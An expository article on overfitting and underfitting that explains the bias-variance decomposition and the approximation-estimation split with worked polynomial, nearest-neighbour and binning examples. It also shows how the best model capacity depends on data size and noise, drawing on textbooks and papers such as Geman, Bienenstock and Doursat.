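# Overfitting and underfitting as a mismatch between model capacity and the complexity of the target relationship

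## What overfitting and underfitting are

In statistics and machine learning, overfitting and underfitting are two ways a model fitted to examples can predict badly. An underfitted model is too simple, or too tightly constrained, to capture a pattern in the examples. An overfitted model captures accidents of the particular examples as well as the pattern, and those accidents distort its predictions. A straight line fitted to a year of daily temperatures underfits because it misses the seasons. A curve that passes through every reading overfits because it includes daily fluctuations that will not recur on the same dates next year.

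The usual explanation is that a model underfits when it can represent too little for the relationship behind the data, and overfits when it can represent too much. Large neural networks are hard to reconcile with this explanation because they can fit their training examples exactly and still predict new ones well. We need a few exact definitions to judge how much of the explanation still holds.

### The learning setting

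Supervised learning starts from n examples, each an input x paired with an output y. *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), a review chapter for particle physicists, uses a detector as an example, where x is a list of energy readings from d sensors and y records whether an electron or a proton produced them. The pairs are sampled from an unknown probability distribution. The theory assumes that the samples are independent and that future examples come from the same distribution. If the distribution later changes, predictions usually get worse, but this is a separate problem from overfitting.

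The input rarely settles the output completely. When y is a number, its average at each input x defines the target function f, and the rest is noise:

y = f(x) + ε

Here ε has mean zero and, for simplicity, the same variance σ² at every input. This noise need not be truly random. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016) point out in *Deep Learning* that y may depend deterministically on variables that the inputs leave out.

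The modeller then picks a hypothesis class, the set of functions that the model can represent. All straight lines b + wx form one such class, with p = 2 parameters. All quadratics form a larger class, which contains the lines. The larger the variety of functions a class can fit, the higher its capacity, a notion with several formal measures. Fitting means searching the class for the function h with the lowest training error, which for numerical outputs is usually the average squared miss on the n examples:

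training error = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − h(xᵢ))²

What the modeller wants to be small is the true error, the expected squared miss on a new example. For any fixed function h the miss is y − h(x) = ε + (f(x) − h(x)). Squaring this and averaging over new examples leaves two terms, because the cross term vanishes when ε averages zero:

true error = σ² + E[(f(x) − h(x))²]

No function can have an expected squared error below σ². The second term, the average squared distance from the target function, is the only part that a better model can reduce. Averaging over training sets as well splits that distance into bias and variance. When the output is a label such as "electron", both errors are usually measured as the fraction of labels that are wrong.

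The generalisation gap is true error minus training error. For a function chosen before anyone looked at the data, the gap is zero on average, since the training examples are then as good a sample as any other. Fitting a function to the data makes its training error "optimistically biased", as Mitchell (1997) puts it in the slides to a standard textbook. Fleuret, in *Over and under fitting*, explains why with a job interview in which every candidate guesses the answers to ten yes/no questions. A single candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of a perfect score, but among a thousand candidates, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 62%. Picking the function in a class that does best on ten training examples is similar, and a larger class is like having more candidates.

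We can't compute a model's true error because we don't know the data distribution, so we estimate it on a test set of examples that weren't used to fit the model. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, calculates that estimating a classifier's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes around 10,000 test examples.

### A line, a quadratic and a degree-9 polynomial

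The standard illustration fits three curves to a few points from a quadratic. In this example, the target function is f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1. The training data are ten inputs spaced evenly from −1 to 1, with noise of standard deviation 0.2 added to each output, so σ² = 0.04. Least squares fits each model class by minimising the squared training error. The errors below are averages over many draws of the noise, with new inputs spread evenly over the range.

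| Fitted function | Parameters p | Training error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Quadratic | 3 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Degree-9 polynomial | 10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The line gets the average height roughly right, and it is right that there is no overall slope. It has no way to bend. The best line for this target is flat, at height 1/3, and its average squared distance from x² is 4/45, or about 0.09, more than twice the noise variance. More data would not bring that down. This is underfitting, and it is visible in the training error, which is about four times σ². (The line does slightly worse on the training points than on new ones only because the ten points include both ends of the range, where it misses by most.)

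The quadratic, the best of the three models, has the right form but does not recover x² exactly. Its three coefficients fit some of the noise, which lowers the training error below 0.04 and raises the true error above it.

The degree-9 polynomial has ten coefficients, so it passes through all ten points. It can also represent the target x² exactly, with the other coefficients set to zero. The fitted curve stays reasonably close to the target in the middle of the range but swings away from it near the ends. Halfway between an end point and its neighbor, its typical error is about six times the noise, or 1.2, while the target only ranges from 0 to 1. The training error is zero, so it doesn't reflect these errors between the points.

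All of that damage comes from noise. Only one polynomial of degree 9 or less passes through ten given points, so if the outputs had no noise, the degree-9 fit would be x² exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues draw the same three curves, but their outputs follow the quadratic without noise, and their overfitting comes from having fewer points than coefficients. Infinitely many degree-9 curves fit those points perfectly, and the one their procedure picks has a deep valley between two training points. Riddle (1999) lists both noise and too few training examples as causes of overfitting in lecture notes on decision trees.

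Real data mix signal and noise. Deep Learning with Python, a programming textbook, gives the example of a word that appears in 100 reviews, 54 of them positive. A fair coin gives 54 or more heads in 100 tosses about one time in four, so the word may well carry no information about whether a review is positive, but a model with a free parameter for each word will use it anyway.

### Two definitions of overfitting

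Textbooks define overfitting in two ways that sound alike but can classify the same model differently. Under the gap definition, Goodfellow and colleagues write that overfitting "occurs when the gap between the training error and test error is too ...", and Duarte and colleagues likewise treat a large difference between these errors as the sign of overfitting. Under the rival definition, given by Riddle, a function overfits if some rival function in the same class has a higher error on the training examples but a lower error over the whole distribution.

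A classifier with a large gap between training and test accuracy often also does worse on test data than another classifier the learner could have produced. In a passage quoted on Datacadamia's *Machine Learning* page, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos describes a classifier that is 100% accurate on training data and 50% accurate on test data, when the learner could have produced one that is 75% accurate on both.

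The definitions disagree when data are scarce. Suppose we keep only four of the ten points, those at −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1, and fit again with the same noise. The quadratic now has an average training error of 0.01 and an average true error of about 0.063, six times as large. By the gap definition, that looks like overfitting. But a line or a constant fitted to the same four points has a true error of about 0.19, and a cubic, which passes through all four, has a true error of about 0.077. The quadratic is the best of these choices despite its large gap, and switching to a simpler class because of the gap would triple the error.

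Going back to ten points shrinks the quadratic's gap from about 0.05 to 0.02 without changing the model. Goodfellow and colleagues also note that a model with optimal capacity can still have a large gap, and they suggest adding training examples to reduce it.

The gap definition also fails in the other direction. Dive into Deep Learning observes that a classifier that ignores its training data has no gap on average but is useless. At the opposite extreme, the one-nearest-neighbour rule copies the output of the closest training example. Its training error is zero whenever no two inputs coincide, so its gap equals its true error. Yet Fleuret notes that, with enough data, its error rate tends to less than twice the best possible. The gap measures how far the training error is from the true error, not whether a different model would have predicted better.

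Taken literally, the rival definition counts almost any least-squares fit to noisy data as overfitting. In the ten-point example, the true function x² is itself in the quadratic class. Its average training error is 0.04, worse than the fitted quadratic's 0.03, but its true error is 0.04, better than the fitted quadratic's 0.05. The fitted quadratic therefore "overfits" relative to x². The definition becomes useful when the rivals are limited to functions the modeller could have obtained from the same data, by choosing another class or another way of fitting. For choosing a model, then, overfitting means lowering the training error in a way that raises the true error.

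### The mismatch claim

In chapter 5 of *Deep Learning*, Goodfellow and colleagues give a careful version of the claim that capacity should match the problem. They write that learning algorithms generally perform best when their capacity suits both "the true complexity of the task" and "the amount of training data". They define capacity informally, as the ability to fit a wide variety of functions. They add that the fitting procedure may fail to find the best function in the model's class of functions, so a model's effective capacity can be lower than the size of its class suggests.

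Two sentences later, the chapter leaves out the amount of data when it warns of capacity "higher than needed to solve the present task". It then describes the quadratic in its three-curve picture as "perfectly matched to the true structure of the task". Popular accounts compare capacity only with the complexity of the task. TechTarget, for example, attributes underfitting to "using a too-simple model for a complex problem".

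Under the popular form, a quadratic target calls for a quadratic model however many training examples there are. Under the careful form, the right capacity can change while the target stays the same. In the chapter's experiment with data from a noisy degree-5 polynomial, for example, the model degree that predicts best rises as the training set grows, then levels off.

Even the careful wording omits noise, which matters just as much. Halving the standard deviation of the noise in the ten-point example, to 0.1, reduces the degree-9 polynomial's true error from 0.30 to about 0.08. The line's error is then about 0.11, so the most overfitted of the three curves predicts better than the underfitted one, even though the target, the ten inputs and the three classes of function are the same.

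## How prediction error splits into bias and variance

The true error of a fixed function is σ² plus its average squared distance from the target function. But the function a learner produces depends on its sample of n examples, so a good or bad result on one sample may be luck. Averaging over all the training sets that the same source could supply separates the error from predictions that are wrong on average from the error from predictions that scatter widely around a reasonable average.

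### The derivation for squared error

Let ĥ be the function that a learner fits to a random training set, and fix one input x. Over many training sets of size n, the prediction ĥ(x) has an average, h̄(x) = E[ĥ(x)]. A new example at x has the output y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the training set. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024), in *Another view on generalization*, a set of lecture notes, add and subtract the average prediction inside the error:

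ĥ(x) − y = (ĥ(x) − h̄(x)) + (h̄(x) − f(x)) − ε

Write a for ĥ(x) − h̄(x), the distance of this particular fit from the average fit, and b for h̄(x) − f(x), which is the bias. Squaring gives

(a + b − ε)² = a² + b² + ε² + 2ab − 2aε − 2bε

Now average over training sets and over the new noise. The bias b is a constant at this x, because it depends on no particular training set. So the average of 2ab is 2b·E[a], and E[a] = E[ĥ(x)] − h̄(x) = 0 by the definition of h̄. The two terms containing ε vanish as well, since ε averages zero and is independent of a. Only the squares remain:

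E[(ĥ(x) − y)²] = (h̄(x) − f(x))² + E[(ĥ(x) − h̄(x))²] + σ²

In words, the expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise. Averaging over inputs x as well gives the learner's expected true error. (Many authors call the squared term simply "bias".)

Here is the split for the three polynomials fitted to ten noisy points from x², with σ² = 0.04:

| Fitted function | Squared bias | Variance | Noise | True error |
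|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.094 | 0.007 | 0.04 | 0.14 |
| Quadratic | 0 | 0.010 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Degree-9 polynomial | 0 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The line's predictions hardly change from sample to sample and are wrong in the same way each time. The degree-9 polynomial has no bias. Its individual curves fall above the target as often as below it, and their average is exactly x².

Nobody can calculate bias and variance exactly from one real data set, because the calculation requires the target function and many training sets. Bias and variance are mostly tools for reasoning about learners, and researchers estimate them in simulations or by splitting a large data set.

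### A constant against a line

In *Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, a Caltech lecture, Abu-Mostafa (2012) gives an example in which the model that can approximate the target more closely makes much worse predictions. The target is sin(πx), with x uniform between −1 and 1, and the training set is two noiseless points on the curve. One learner fits a constant, h(x) = b, and the other a line, h(x) = ax + b. Bloch and colleagues work out the same example by integration.

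For the constant model, least squares sets b to the average of the two outputs, (sin πx₁ + sin πx₂)/2. Positive and negative outputs are equally likely, so the average prediction is zero everywhere, and the squared bias is the average of sin²(πx), which is 1/2. The variance is the average of b². Each squared sine contributes 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and the product of the two sines averages to zero because the inputs are independent and each sine averages to zero. The variance is therefore 1/4, and the expected error is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

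The line passes through both points, so its slope is (sin πx₂ − sin πx₁)/(x₂ − x₁). Over all pairs of inputs the slope averages 0.776 and the intercept averages zero, so the average prediction is 0.776x. Its squared distance from the target, averaged over x, is

0.776²/3 − 2(0.776)/π + 1/2 ≈ 0.21

The slope has variance 2.30 and contributes 2.30/3 = 0.77 to the total variance, because x² averages 1/3. The intercept contributes another 0.91, for a total of 1.68.

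| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Line | 0.21 | 1.69 | 1.90 |

The table gives Abu-Mostafa's figures. The integrals come out slightly lower for the line, at 1.68 and 1.88.

This example has no noise, so all of the line's variance comes from which two inputs the sample contains. If an unlucky sample contains 0.8 and 1, the outputs are 0.59 and 0, and the line through the two points has a slope of −2.9. At x = −1 it predicts 5.9, although the target is zero there and never exceeds 1.

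The best possible line has a slope of 3/π, or about 0.95, and an average squared error of 0.196, compared with 0.5 for the best constant. Anyone who knew the target would choose the line. But two points are too few to find a good line, and Abu-Mostafa concludes that one should choose a model to suit the amount of data available.

In this example, the constant has more than twice the squared bias of the line, but replacing the constant with the line would multiply the error by 2.5. This complicates a common reading of the two terms. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022), a paper on classification, takes high bias to suggest that a model is too simple and underfits, and high variance to suggest overfitting.

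### Two models with simple formulas

For some learners we can write the two terms down directly. A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts the output at x by averaging the outputs of the k training examples whose inputs are closest to x. Zhu (2022), in *K-Nearest Neighbor and the Bias-Variance Trade-Off*, uses it to introduce the subject because the single setting k controls both terms. Hold the training inputs fixed and let only the noise vary. The average prediction is then the average of f over the k neighbours, and the scatter around it is the average of k independent noise terms, which has variance σ²/k:

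expected error at x = σ² + [f(x) − average of f over the k neighbours]² + σ²/k

Zhu simulates 200 examples from y = 2 sin x + ε, with x between 0 and 2π and σ² = 1. At the crest of the curve, x = π/2, the formula gives these values if the inputs are evenly spaced:

| k | Squared bias | Variance | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 33 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
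| 100 | 0.53 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

With 100 neighbours, the model averages over half of the range, and most of those neighbours lie well below the crest. The best value of k at this point is about 33. A larger k lowers the model's capacity, and at k = n the model predicts the same number everywhere.

Linear regression with p parameters also has exact formulas, provided that the target lies in the model's class, so that there is no bias. Think of the n training outputs as one vector with n components. Least squares projects this vector onto the p-dimensional space of outputs that the model can produce. The part of the vector that comes from the target already lies in that space, so the projection doesn't change it. The noise has an expected squared length of nσ², spread evenly over all n dimensions, and the projection keeps the share that falls in p of them. The fit therefore absorbs noise with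 an expected squared length of pσ² and leaves (n − p)σ² in the residuals. Dividing by n gives

expected training error = σ²(1 − p/n)

Now suppose new outputs arrive at the same n inputs, with fresh noise. The prediction errors contain the absorbed noise, pσ², and the fresh noise, nσ², which are independent of each other:

expected error with fresh noise = σ²(1 + p/n)

Abu-Mostafa states both results with d + 1 in place of p, for a model with d inputs and a constant. The variance is σ²p/n, and the difference between the two errors is twice that. As n grows, the training error rises towards σ² and the error on fresh outputs falls towards it. The nearest-neighbour variance σ²/k equals σ²p/n when p = n/k, which explains why Zhu counts a nearest-neighbour model as having roughly n/k parameters, although it has none in the ordinary sense.

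The condition "at the same inputs" matters. For the quadratic with p = 3 and n = 10, the formulas give a training error of 0.028 and a prediction error of 0.052, close to the actual training error of 0.03 and the true error of 0.05 on new inputs. For the degree-9 polynomial they give 0 and 0.08. The 0.08 is far below the true error of 0.30 because it leaves out the errors between the training points.

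### Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat on neural networks

Heskes's *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) credits Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat with introducing the decomposition to machine learning in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (1992). They used it to argue against the hope that general-purpose neural networks would learn tasks such as vision and speech from raw examples.

Geman and colleagues start from a mathematical guarantee that many flexible methods, including nearest-neighbour models, decision trees and neural networks, can approach the best possible predictor for essentially any target as the training set grows without limit. The modeller has to remove bias by adding hidden units or shrinking the share of the data in each neighbourhood, but slowly enough that the variance also goes to zero. The guarantee is of little help with a training set of fixed size, where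 a model that can fit almost anything has high variance because it is sensitive to the accidents of its sample. A model with a strong built-in form needs far fewer examples if the form is right, but if it's wrong, more data will not remove the bias. Geman and colleagues summarise the choice by saying that "dedicated machines are harder to build but easier to train".

Their experiments measured both terms. In the first set, each input was a point in a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 high, and a sine curve running across the rectangle separated two classes, coded as +0.9 and −0.9. In the easy version, the curve determined each point's class exactly. In the noisy version, the researchers moved each point to a random spot within one unit before assigning its class. They knew the target because they had built the task. They drew 100 training sets, each with 50 examples from each class, fitted the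 same type of model to each set, and computed the average prediction and the scatter around it.

Bias rose and variance fell as the number of neighbours increased. Two or three neighbours gave the lowest error in the easy version, and eight or nine did in the noisy version. Neural networks with one hidden layer showed the same pattern, with 15 hidden units working best on the easy task and a single hidden unit on the noisy one. A single hidden unit can only separate the classes with a straight line, yet the best boundary in the noisy version is still very nearly the original sine curve. The noise does smooth the target function near the boundary, but the best model changes mostly because the curve is much harder to locate from 100 noisy examples.

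The second set used 1,200 images of digits handwritten by 12 people, each stored as 16 × 16 black or white pixels. The digits were neat, so the researchers made the task harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. They set aside 600 digits for testing and repeatedly drew training sets of 200 from the other 600. With nearest neighbours, the results again followed the textbook pattern.

Bias and variance followed a less regular pattern in the networks. One with four hidden units reached its lowest total error after about 100 training steps. Further training kept improving its fit to the training digits, but its variance rose and its predictions got worse. That network had more than 1,000 weights for 200 training images, so its size alone did not determine how badly it overfitted. Geman and colleagues then compared networks of up to 24 hidden units, stopping each where its total error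 was lowest. In general, bias fell and variance rose with size, but variance dipped for the largest networks. They attributed the dip to incomplete training and their choice of stopping points. The network with the lowest error misclassified about 40% of digits.

These measurements are rougher than the ones on artificial data. Two training sets of 200 drawn from the same pool of 600 share about 67 digits on average, which probably makes the variance look smaller than it is. The researchers also had to treat the correct label as the target function, so any ambiguity in the corrupted images counts as bias.

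In a final experiment, Geman and colleagues returned to the clean digits and changed the built-in assumptions. An ordinary nearest-neighbour model measured the distance between two images by counting the pixels that differ. The researchers replaced this with a measure of how much one image has to be deformed to match the other, so that shifting a digit sideways adds nothing to the distance and tilting a stroke adds little. The nearest-neighbour model had done about as well as the best neural network when it counted pixels, and it did clearly better than both with the deformation measure and the same training examples. Zhu reports a similar gain on digits scanned from envelopes by the US Postal Service, with 7,291 training images and 2,007 test images. A one-nearest-neighbour model had an error rate of 5.6% with ordinary distance and 2.6% with tangent distance, which largely ignores small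 shifts and rotations.

Geman and colleagues concluded from this that the main problem in modelling perception is to find the right built-in structure, and that learning is secondary. Bias does no harm if it excludes only functions that the task never needs. They accepted that flexible methods work well in some settings, such as credit scoring, where lenders have many thousands of past loans and only about 20 facts about each applicant. But they argued that for recognising objects in real scenes, "too many examples would be needed".

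That forecast was too pessimistic. It was based on the assumption that training sets would stay small relative to the task, and the paper gives no estimate of how many images object recognition would take. Neural networks later learned to recognize objects from collections of more than a million labelled photographs. The paper's advice about design held up better, since the first of those networks to succeed were convolutional. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, a built-in assumption much like the one in the deformation measure.

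### The identity and the tradeoff

The decomposition holds for every learner and every target function, as long as the loss is squared error and the noise in the new observation is independent of the training set. The derivation doesn't involve a hypothesis class or a number of parameters, so it doesn't show how bias and variance change as a model grows. The bias-variance tradeoff is the further claim that bias falls and variance rises as capacity increases, and that the true error is lowest at an intermediate capacity. Meila (2022) accordingly calls the tradeoff an "observation" in the lecture notes *Prediction Concepts*, and Geman and colleagues write that there is "often a tradeoff".

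For least squares with p parameters and n ≥ p examples, the variance at the training inputs is provably σ²p/n, so it rises with every added parameter. How much bias each parameter removes depends on the target. In the ten-point example, going from the line to the quadratic removes a squared bias of 0.094 and adds only 0.003 to the variance. Going on to degree 9 multiplies the variance by about 25 and removes no bias, because the quadratic already has none.

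Outside that setting, a bigger model need not have higher variance. Suppose we train ten neural networks on the same examples, starting each from different random weights, and average their predictions. The combined model has ten times as many parameters. Its average prediction over training sets and starting weights is the same as that of one network, so its bias is the same. Its variance is equal or lower. Later measurements of very wide single networks contradict the tradeoff more directly, because variance fell as the networks grew.

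There are also settings in which no method can avoid the trade-off between bias and variance. Derumigny and Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *On lower bounds for the bias-variance trade-off*, asked how small an estimator's variance can be if its bias must stay below a given limit. For models with a fixed, finite number of parameters, there is typically no conflict, and an estimator can have zero bias and finite variance, as the quadratic does. The two terms do conflict when we estimate an unknown function without assuming a parametric form, and *Lower bounds for the trade-off between bias and mean absolute deviation* (2023) adds that even overparametrised models can't avoid this. These bounds apply to estimators that must work for a whole range of target functions. They don't determine whether a particular network's variance will rise as it gets wider, since its bias may be far from the limit.

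Bias depends on the whole procedure, including the fitting method and the size of the training set, and not only on the hypothesis class. In the sine example, the average fitted line has a squared error of 0.207, and the best line has 0.196. That gap is small, but Heskes describes a case in which the average isn't in the class at all. A decision stump predicts one value below a threshold and another above it, so it has one step, but an average of many stumps has many steps.

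### What changes for classification error

When the loss counts wrong labels, prediction error no longer splits cleanly into bias and variance. Heskes calls a decomposition clean if its terms add up to the expected loss, its noise term depends only on the labels, its variance term depends only on the predictions, and its bias term compares one central label with one central prediction. Heskes proves that, apart from some variations, only losses known as Bregman divergences have a clean decomposition. The fraction of wrong labels is not a Bregman divergence, but squared error is. So is cross-entropy, which penalises a classifier according to how little probability it gave to the correct label, if we allow the central prediction to be a rescaled geometric mean instead of an ordinary average.

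Variance can raise or lower a classifier's error at a given input, depending on whether its majority answer, the label it predicts on most training sets, is correct. Suppose the correct label is always "electron". A learner that predicts "electron" on 60% of training sets has an error rate of 40%, and removing the variance by always giving the majority answer would reduce that to zero. If the learner predicts "electron" on only 40% of training sets, its error rate is 60%, and always giving the majority answer would raise that to 100%.

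## Why the best capacity depends on the amount of data

Prediction error can also be divided in a way that works for any loss, including the fraction of wrong labels, which has no clean split into bias and variance. This division compares the error a larger model class removes with the error it adds, so it helps in deciding how much capacity a given amount of data can support.

### Approximation error and estimation error

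Suppose the best possible classifier mislabels 5% of new detector events. The modeller's hypothesis class contains nothing that good, and its best member mislabels 8%. Fitting to a finite sample doesn't find that member either, and the learned function mislabels 12%. The learned function's excess error is 7 percentage points, and it has two parts:

approximation error = true error of the best function in the class − true error of the best possible predictor = 3 points

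estimation error = true error of the learned function − true error of the best function in the class = 4 points

The approximation error depends only on the class and the data distribution, so more data doesn't change it. Enlarging the class can lower it but never raise it. The estimation error depends on the sample and usually shrinks as n grows. Brown and Ali (2024) explain in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation* that it tends to rise with the size of the class, because a small sample can't reliably tell many functions apart. They credit the split to Vapnik and Chervonenkis, who founded statistical learning theory in the 1970s. If the fitting procedure stops short of the lowest training error, the extra true error that results is called the optimisation error.

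Many authors treat this split as the bias-variance decomposition under other names. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008), an overview of the field, says that statisticians call the estimation error "variance" and the approximation error "bias". A more careful account in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes the two pairs as qualitatively similar but not the same.

Brown and Ali worked out the exact relation for squared error and the other Bregman divergences. The bias equals the approximation error plus a term they call estimation bias, which is the true error of the average prediction minus that of the best function in the class. The variance is the rest of the expected estimation error plus any optimisation error.

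The estimation bias can be negative, because an average of fitted functions, such as many decision stumps, may have lower error than any function in the class. In one simulation, Brown and Ali grew regression trees of increasing depth on artificial data. Beyond depth six, the bias was zero, but the best tree of that depth still had a positive approximation error. A learner can therefore have zero bias even when its class is too small for the target.

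Brown and Ali add that the two splits coincide for ordinary least squares because the average fitted function is the best one in the class. This is true if the inputs stay fixed from sample to sample, or if the target lies in the class. It is false for lines fitted through two random points on the sine curve, because their average slope is lower than the slope of the best line. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) traces such complications to combining a wrong model with random inputs. The best line for a curved target depends on where the inputs fall, and so does each fitted line.

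### How many bins to use

With evenly spaced inputs and a simple model, the two splits agree and we can calculate the best capacity exactly. Let the target be a straight line, f(x) = Lx, for x between 0 and 1. The n training inputs are at the centres of n equal intervals of this range, and the outputs have noise variance σ². A modeller who doesn't know the target's shape divides the range into m equal bins and predicts the average training output in each bin. This is the least-squares fit among functions that are constant on each bin, so the model has m parameters.

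Within one bin, the target climbs by L/m. The average prediction is the target's height at the centre of the bin, so the target's distance from it ranges evenly from −L/(2m) to L/(2m). The average square of such a quantity is its range squared over 12, which gives a squared bias of L²/(12m²). The variance is σ²m/n, the least-squares formula with p = m. Adding the two gives

expected excess error = L²/(12m²) + σ²m/n

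More bins shrink the first term and raise the second. The sum is smallest where its derivative with respect to m is zero, that is, where L²/(6m³) = σ²/n. Solving for m gives

best m = (L²n / 6σ²)^(1/3)

Take a slope of 6, a noise variance of 1 and 36 examples. The formula gives m = 6, and the error on either side of it looks like this:

| Bins m | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
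| 1 | 3.00 | 0.03 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| 36 | 0.002 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With 36 bins, each example has its own bin and the model fits the noise exactly. At the best m, the variance is twice the squared bias, although the two curves are often drawn crossing there.

With 36,000 examples from the same line, the best number of bins rises to 60 and the error falls to 0.0025. Keeping the six bins that were best for 36 examples would give an error of 0.083, about 33 times as large, and almost all of it would be approximation error. The six-bin model would now be underfitting, although neither it nor the target has changed.

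| Slope L | Noise variance σ² | Examples n | Best m | Examples per bin | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 36 | 3 | 12 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 1 | 36 | 6 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 1 | 36,000 | 60 | 600 | 0.0025 |
| 48 | 1 | 36,000 | 240 | 150 | 0.01 |

The best m depends on L, n and σ² only through L²n/σ². Making the line eight times as steep, collecting 64 times as much data, or cutting the noise variance by a factor of 64 therefore makes the best m four times as large.

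The same arithmetic gives the amount of data at which extra capacity starts to help. With L = 6, going from 6 bins to 12 lowers the approximation error from 0.083 to 0.021 and adds 6σ²/n to the variance. If the noise variance σ² is 1, this reduces the total error only when n is above 96. If σ² is 4, n must be above 384.

The result doesn't depend on the target being a line. Castro (2011), in *A Simple Regression Problem*, analyses the same model for every target whose slope never exceeds L in size. The squared bias is then at most L²/m² and the variance is still about σ²m/n, so the best m grows like n^(1/3) and the error shrinks like n^(−2/3). Castro also quotes a lower bound showing that no method can achieve a faster rate for all such targets at once. He notes that the targets are continuous, while every non-constant function in the model class has jumps. The class therefore achieves the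 best possible rate even though the only targets it contains are constant functions.

### Smooth targets and many inputs

How fast the error falls as n grows is called the convergence rate. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, found the best possible rate for targets with s derivatives and d input dimensions. For squared error it is

n^(−2s/(2s+d))

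A rough version of the bin calculation, with the input space divided into cubes of side h, explains the exponent. If the target has s derivatives, a polynomial of degree s − 1 fitted within a cube can approximate it to within about h^s, so the squared bias is of order h^(2s). There are about 1/h^d cubes with about nh^d examples in each, so the variance is of order 1/(nh^d). The two terms balance when h^(2s+d) is about 1/n, and the error is then about n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The best number of cubes grows like n^(d/(2s+d)), which for s = 1 and d = 1 is n^(1/3), as before.

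High dimension is costly because nearby examples become rare. Cutting each axis into ten pieces gives ten cells when there is one input and ten billion when there are ten inputs. Few data sets could put even one example in each. The modeller can use wider cells, but then each prediction averages over regions where the target varies a lot. The rate translates into the following requirements, which ignore constant factors and give the factor by which n must grow to cut the excess error tenfold:

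| Input dimensions d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 18 | 13 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 3,200 | 100 |
| 20 | 100,000,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

When the target is linear, linear regression needs only ten times the data to cut its error by a factor of ten, whatever the number of inputs d. Balakrishnan (2016) makes this comparison in *Probability and Mathematical Statistics I*. The error of linear regression is roughly proportional to d/n, where n is the number of examples, so extra inputs still hurt, but the damage grows in proportion to their number, not exponentially. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, calls the exponential data requirement unavoidable when all we know about the target is that its slope is bounded.

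Knowing more about the target can help a great deal if the model can use that knowledge, but plain bins cannot. Bach shows that a bin model's predictions still go up in steps on the straight stretches of a target. The line f(x) = Lx has derivatives of every order, but the bin model's error on it still falls only like n^(−2/3). A modeller who knew that the target was a line could fit its two coefficients instead, for an excess error of about 2σ²/n. With σ² = 1, that error is 0.056 for 36 examples, compared with 0.25 for the best bins. For 36,000 examples, it is 0.000056, about 45 times lower than with the best bins.

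Partial knowledge of the target can be almost as valuable. Stone (1985) showed in *Additive Regression and Other Nonparametric Models* that when the target is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, the optimal rate is the same with many inputs as with one. If the target with 20 inputs and s = 1 in the table above were additive, a tenfold improvement would take about 32 times the data instead of 100 billion times. If the target isn't additive, the method approaches the closest additive function, and the difference remains as approximation error.

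### A degree-2 fit against a degree-10 fit

The bin model suited a modeller who knew little about the target. *Learning From Data*, a textbook by Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin (2012), uses an experiment to examine how a modeller should use exact knowledge of the target's form. The experiment compares polynomial models of degree 2 and degree 10 on 15 noisy points from a polynomial of degree 10. In a second case, the target is a polynomial of degree 50 and the 15 points have no noise.

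| Target | Fitted polynomial | Training error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree 10, noisy | Degree 2 | 0.050 | 0.127 |
| Degree 10, noisy | Degree 10 | 0.034 | 9.00 |
| Degree 50, no noise | Degree 2 | 0.029 | 0.120 |
| Degree 50, no noise | Degree 10 | 0.00001 | 7,680 |

In the first case, Abu-Mostafa and colleagues compare two learners who both know that the target has degree 10. One fits a degree-10 polynomial, which can match the target exactly. The other fits a degree-2 polynomial, which cannot, but its error on new data is about 70 times smaller. Fifteen noisy points are too few to pin down 11 coefficients, but they are enough to find three that capture the general trend. The book uses this result to argue against what it calls a "folklore belief" that learning goes best when the modeller builds in as much information about the target as possible.

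The book concedes that the result would reverse without noise, because the learner with the larger class would then recover the target perfectly.

A result from a single sample of 15 points could be a fluke, and an example with errors as large as 7,680 might have been chosen for effect. Abu-Mostafa and colleagues raise this objection themselves and answer it with a larger simulation. They generated random target polynomials by putting random weights on the Legendre polynomials, a standard family of increasingly wiggly curves, and scaled the targets so that their average squared value was 1. They drew the inputs at random between −1 and 1, fitted polynomials of degree 2 and degree 10, and subtracted the true error of the degree-2 fit from that of the degree-10 fit, so a positive difference means the degree-10 fit did worse. They averaged this difference over many runs for each combination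 of sample size, noise variance and target degree.

One sweep used targets of degree 20, noise variances from 0 to 2, and samples of roughly 80 to 120 points. The larger model class did worse as the noise increased and better as the sample grew. The boundaries between levels of overfitting were roughly straight lines, so offsetting an increase in noise required a proportional increase in data, as expected if overfitting depends mainly on σ²/n.

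In the other sweep, they held the noise variance at 0.1 and raised the target's degree as high as 100. Higher-degree targets also led to more overfitting by the degree-10 polynomial, though less regularly, which is the opposite of what the popular formula predicts.

We can calculate part of the reason from how the targets are scaled. For targets of degree 10, the best quadratic leaves an average squared error of 0.30 and the best degree-10 polynomial leaves none. For targets of degree 100, the errors are 0.53 and 0.34. The advantage of the degree-10 polynomial shrinks from 0.30 to 0.20, while the part of the target it can't represent grows from nothing to more than three times the noise variance.

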